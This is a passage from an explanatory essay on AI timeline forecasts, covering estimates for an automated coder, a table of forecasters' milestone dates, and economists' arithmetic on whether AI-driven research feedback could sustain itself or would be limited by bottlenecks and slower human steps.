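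By August, the AI Futures Project had added two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows what time horizon one would need. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Both gave dates similar to those from the time-horizon method. In the simplest version of the uplift method, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2×, that (uplift − 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20×. On those estimates, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives around May 2028.

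In the worked example, with fixed shares, a 20× speed-up in coding makes research only 1.4 times as fast. So if an automated coder arrived, we could infer little about the speed of AI progress without knowing how well it could do the rest of the work. The group's full model therefore estimates research taste separately. After seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, said those results put Opus 5 level with human experts, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

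The forecasters adjust the model's results for things it leaves out. Lifland expects data shortages to lengthen timelines a little, since the model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and reduced it to 60%. He also gave a 25% chance that hidden steps in AI research would make the next stage, from automated coder to an AI that matches top experts, last at least six months. All the group's forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as technically possible. The group also judged that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

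| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that can build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |
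| Greenblatt, August 2026 | Full automation of AI R&D | Median around 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI that beats people at all jobs | Median around 2033 |

The rows describe different achievements, so their dates aren't directly comparable. Clark's milestone is much more demanding than Lifland's automated coder, yet Clark gave it an earlier date.

Greenblatt told Dwarkesh Patel that he would expect AI to beat people at all jobs probably within a year of fully automating AI R&D, even though his median dates for the two milestones are two or three years apart. These statements are compatible because the gap between the medians can be longer than the typical gap. For example, with invented dates, AI might be equally likely to reach the two milestones in 2029 and 2030, in 2031 and 2036, or in 2032 and 2033. The median dates are then 2031 and 2033, but the gap is one year in two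 of the three cases.

His short gap depends on how much research speeds up. He expects an automated AI company to make four or five years' worth of AI progress in one year. Its supply of chips would hardly grow in that year, so nearly all the progress would have to come from better algorithms. He estimates that five years of overall progress would require about eight years' worth of algorithmic progress.

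He bases this partly on his view that a model trained today with the same computing power as GPT-3 would be somewhat better than GPT-4, which would mean that about six years of better methods alone have produced about three years' worth of progress. Compressing eight years of algorithmic work into one requires an 8× speed-up. With fixed shares, that is impossible if more than an eighth of the work stays at human speed. The broad system in the worked example would fall well short of 8×, so Greenblatt's fast scenario requires either a system that is good at large-run decisions as well as kernels, or research methods that depend much less on those decisions.

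### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again. Cunningham and colleagues, economists who are mostly outside the AI companies, asked when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest calibration, it happens when the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

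- The return to research is how much algorithms improve, in percentage terms, when research effort grows by 1%. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so they set this to 1.
- The next quantity is how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hardly any data exist on this.
- The last is how many index points a company gains from better algorithms. They estimate 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement.

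One extra point of capability must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or 15%, to produce another whole point. Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the current increase. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic staff reported in April 2026 that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so each point produces a little more than half of another point. By this arithmetic, the feedback would somewhat more than double the effect of an outside push and then die away. To reach the 15% threshold, Claude would have had to make the staff about 11 times as productive.

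The gap between 9% and 15% is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues say 4× is very likely an overestimate, and the AI Futures Project reports that Greenblatt's own estimate for AI research labour was 1.7×, which would give only about 3% a point. But they also think the figure has been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The threshold could be wrong as well. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the whole process of training a model becomes about 10× more efficient each year, not 3×. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current estimate. This calculation mixes figures from different years and methods, so it isn't evidence that the loop already sustains itself, but it shows that changing one uncertain input can reverse the conclusion. In a July 2026 note for METR,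 Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that an acceleration might fizzle out for several reasons, none backed by overwhelming evidence, and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Their theoretical models are more useful for comparing the two profiles. In one, "narrow" capabilities improve algorithms while "broad" capabilities produce economic output, and only the narrow ones feed back into research. The feedback loop can then sustain itself even if the AI is poor at everything outside AI R&D. This supports Greenblatt against the objection that a lack of skill in politics or business would stop the acceleration. But the model assumes that the narrow capabilities include everything AI research needs, which Patel doubts.

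Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 10 times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and making it 100 times as efficient raises this only to 1.98. Progress comes in a spurt that stalls near a twofold gain, unless AI starts improving the other process too. A narrowly specialised AI would probably produce spurts of this kind. Some processes also have a natural ceiling. For example, kernels that already use half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect bigger gains where checking results takes few resources, such as making models cheaper to run, than where it takes many, such as designing new architectures.

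### Would strength in R&D be enough?

Patel suspects that AI may still be unable to run a company or win over a president even if it makes years of progress in a single year. Greenblatt expects some transfer to such work, but argues that the world would change radically even without it. AI systems that were extremely good at AI research, chip design, building chip factories, and designing and operating robots could produce far more computing power and robots, which would then produce more of both. He calls this an industrial explosion. He also thinks it would be dangerous, because people might not understand much of what the systems were building.

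Patel restated the argument with an example from the 18th century. Someone who wanted to transform Britain then could have learnt to manoeuvre in Parliament, but could also have arrived with steamships, the telegraph and machine guns. Patel also noted that people can already do a great deal with robots by remote control, so robots mainly lack the software to operate them, a problem close to AI research.

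Greenblatt's argument depends on transfer within a very broad idea of R&D, but not on much transfer from R&D to politics. Unlike a small training run, a new manufacturing process can take months to judge, and much of what TSMC's engineers know is unwritten. *AI 2027* focuses on software for a related reason, since a company can use a better algorithm almost at once but needs a long time to produce a better chip in quantity. Hardware could still matter if the software loop is slow. Halstead thinks that automating hardware work would make a transition of more than five years quite unlikely.

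Research and development also includes work that hardly resembles research. Newman's examples from AI include designing evaluations and managing training runs, and he expects companies to need separate methods, and probably human experts, to improve models at law, business planning and other fields. A chip factory also needs suppliers, construction crews, safety inspectors and hundreds of staff who have to cooperate. If all this belongs to R&D, a system that excels at R&D must already be good at much of what Patel doubts it can learn. This agrees with Greenblatt's earlier view that a superhuman AI researcher would need nearly all the basic human cognitive skills. Needing such broad skills makes his scenario harder to reach, but a system that reached it would probably not be confined to R&D for long.

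People could do the remaining work, and a company with strong chip designs could easily hire negotiators and lawyers. By Amdahl's law, the slowest human steps would then limit the pace in the factory as they do in the laboratory. Some of those steps depend on other people's consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
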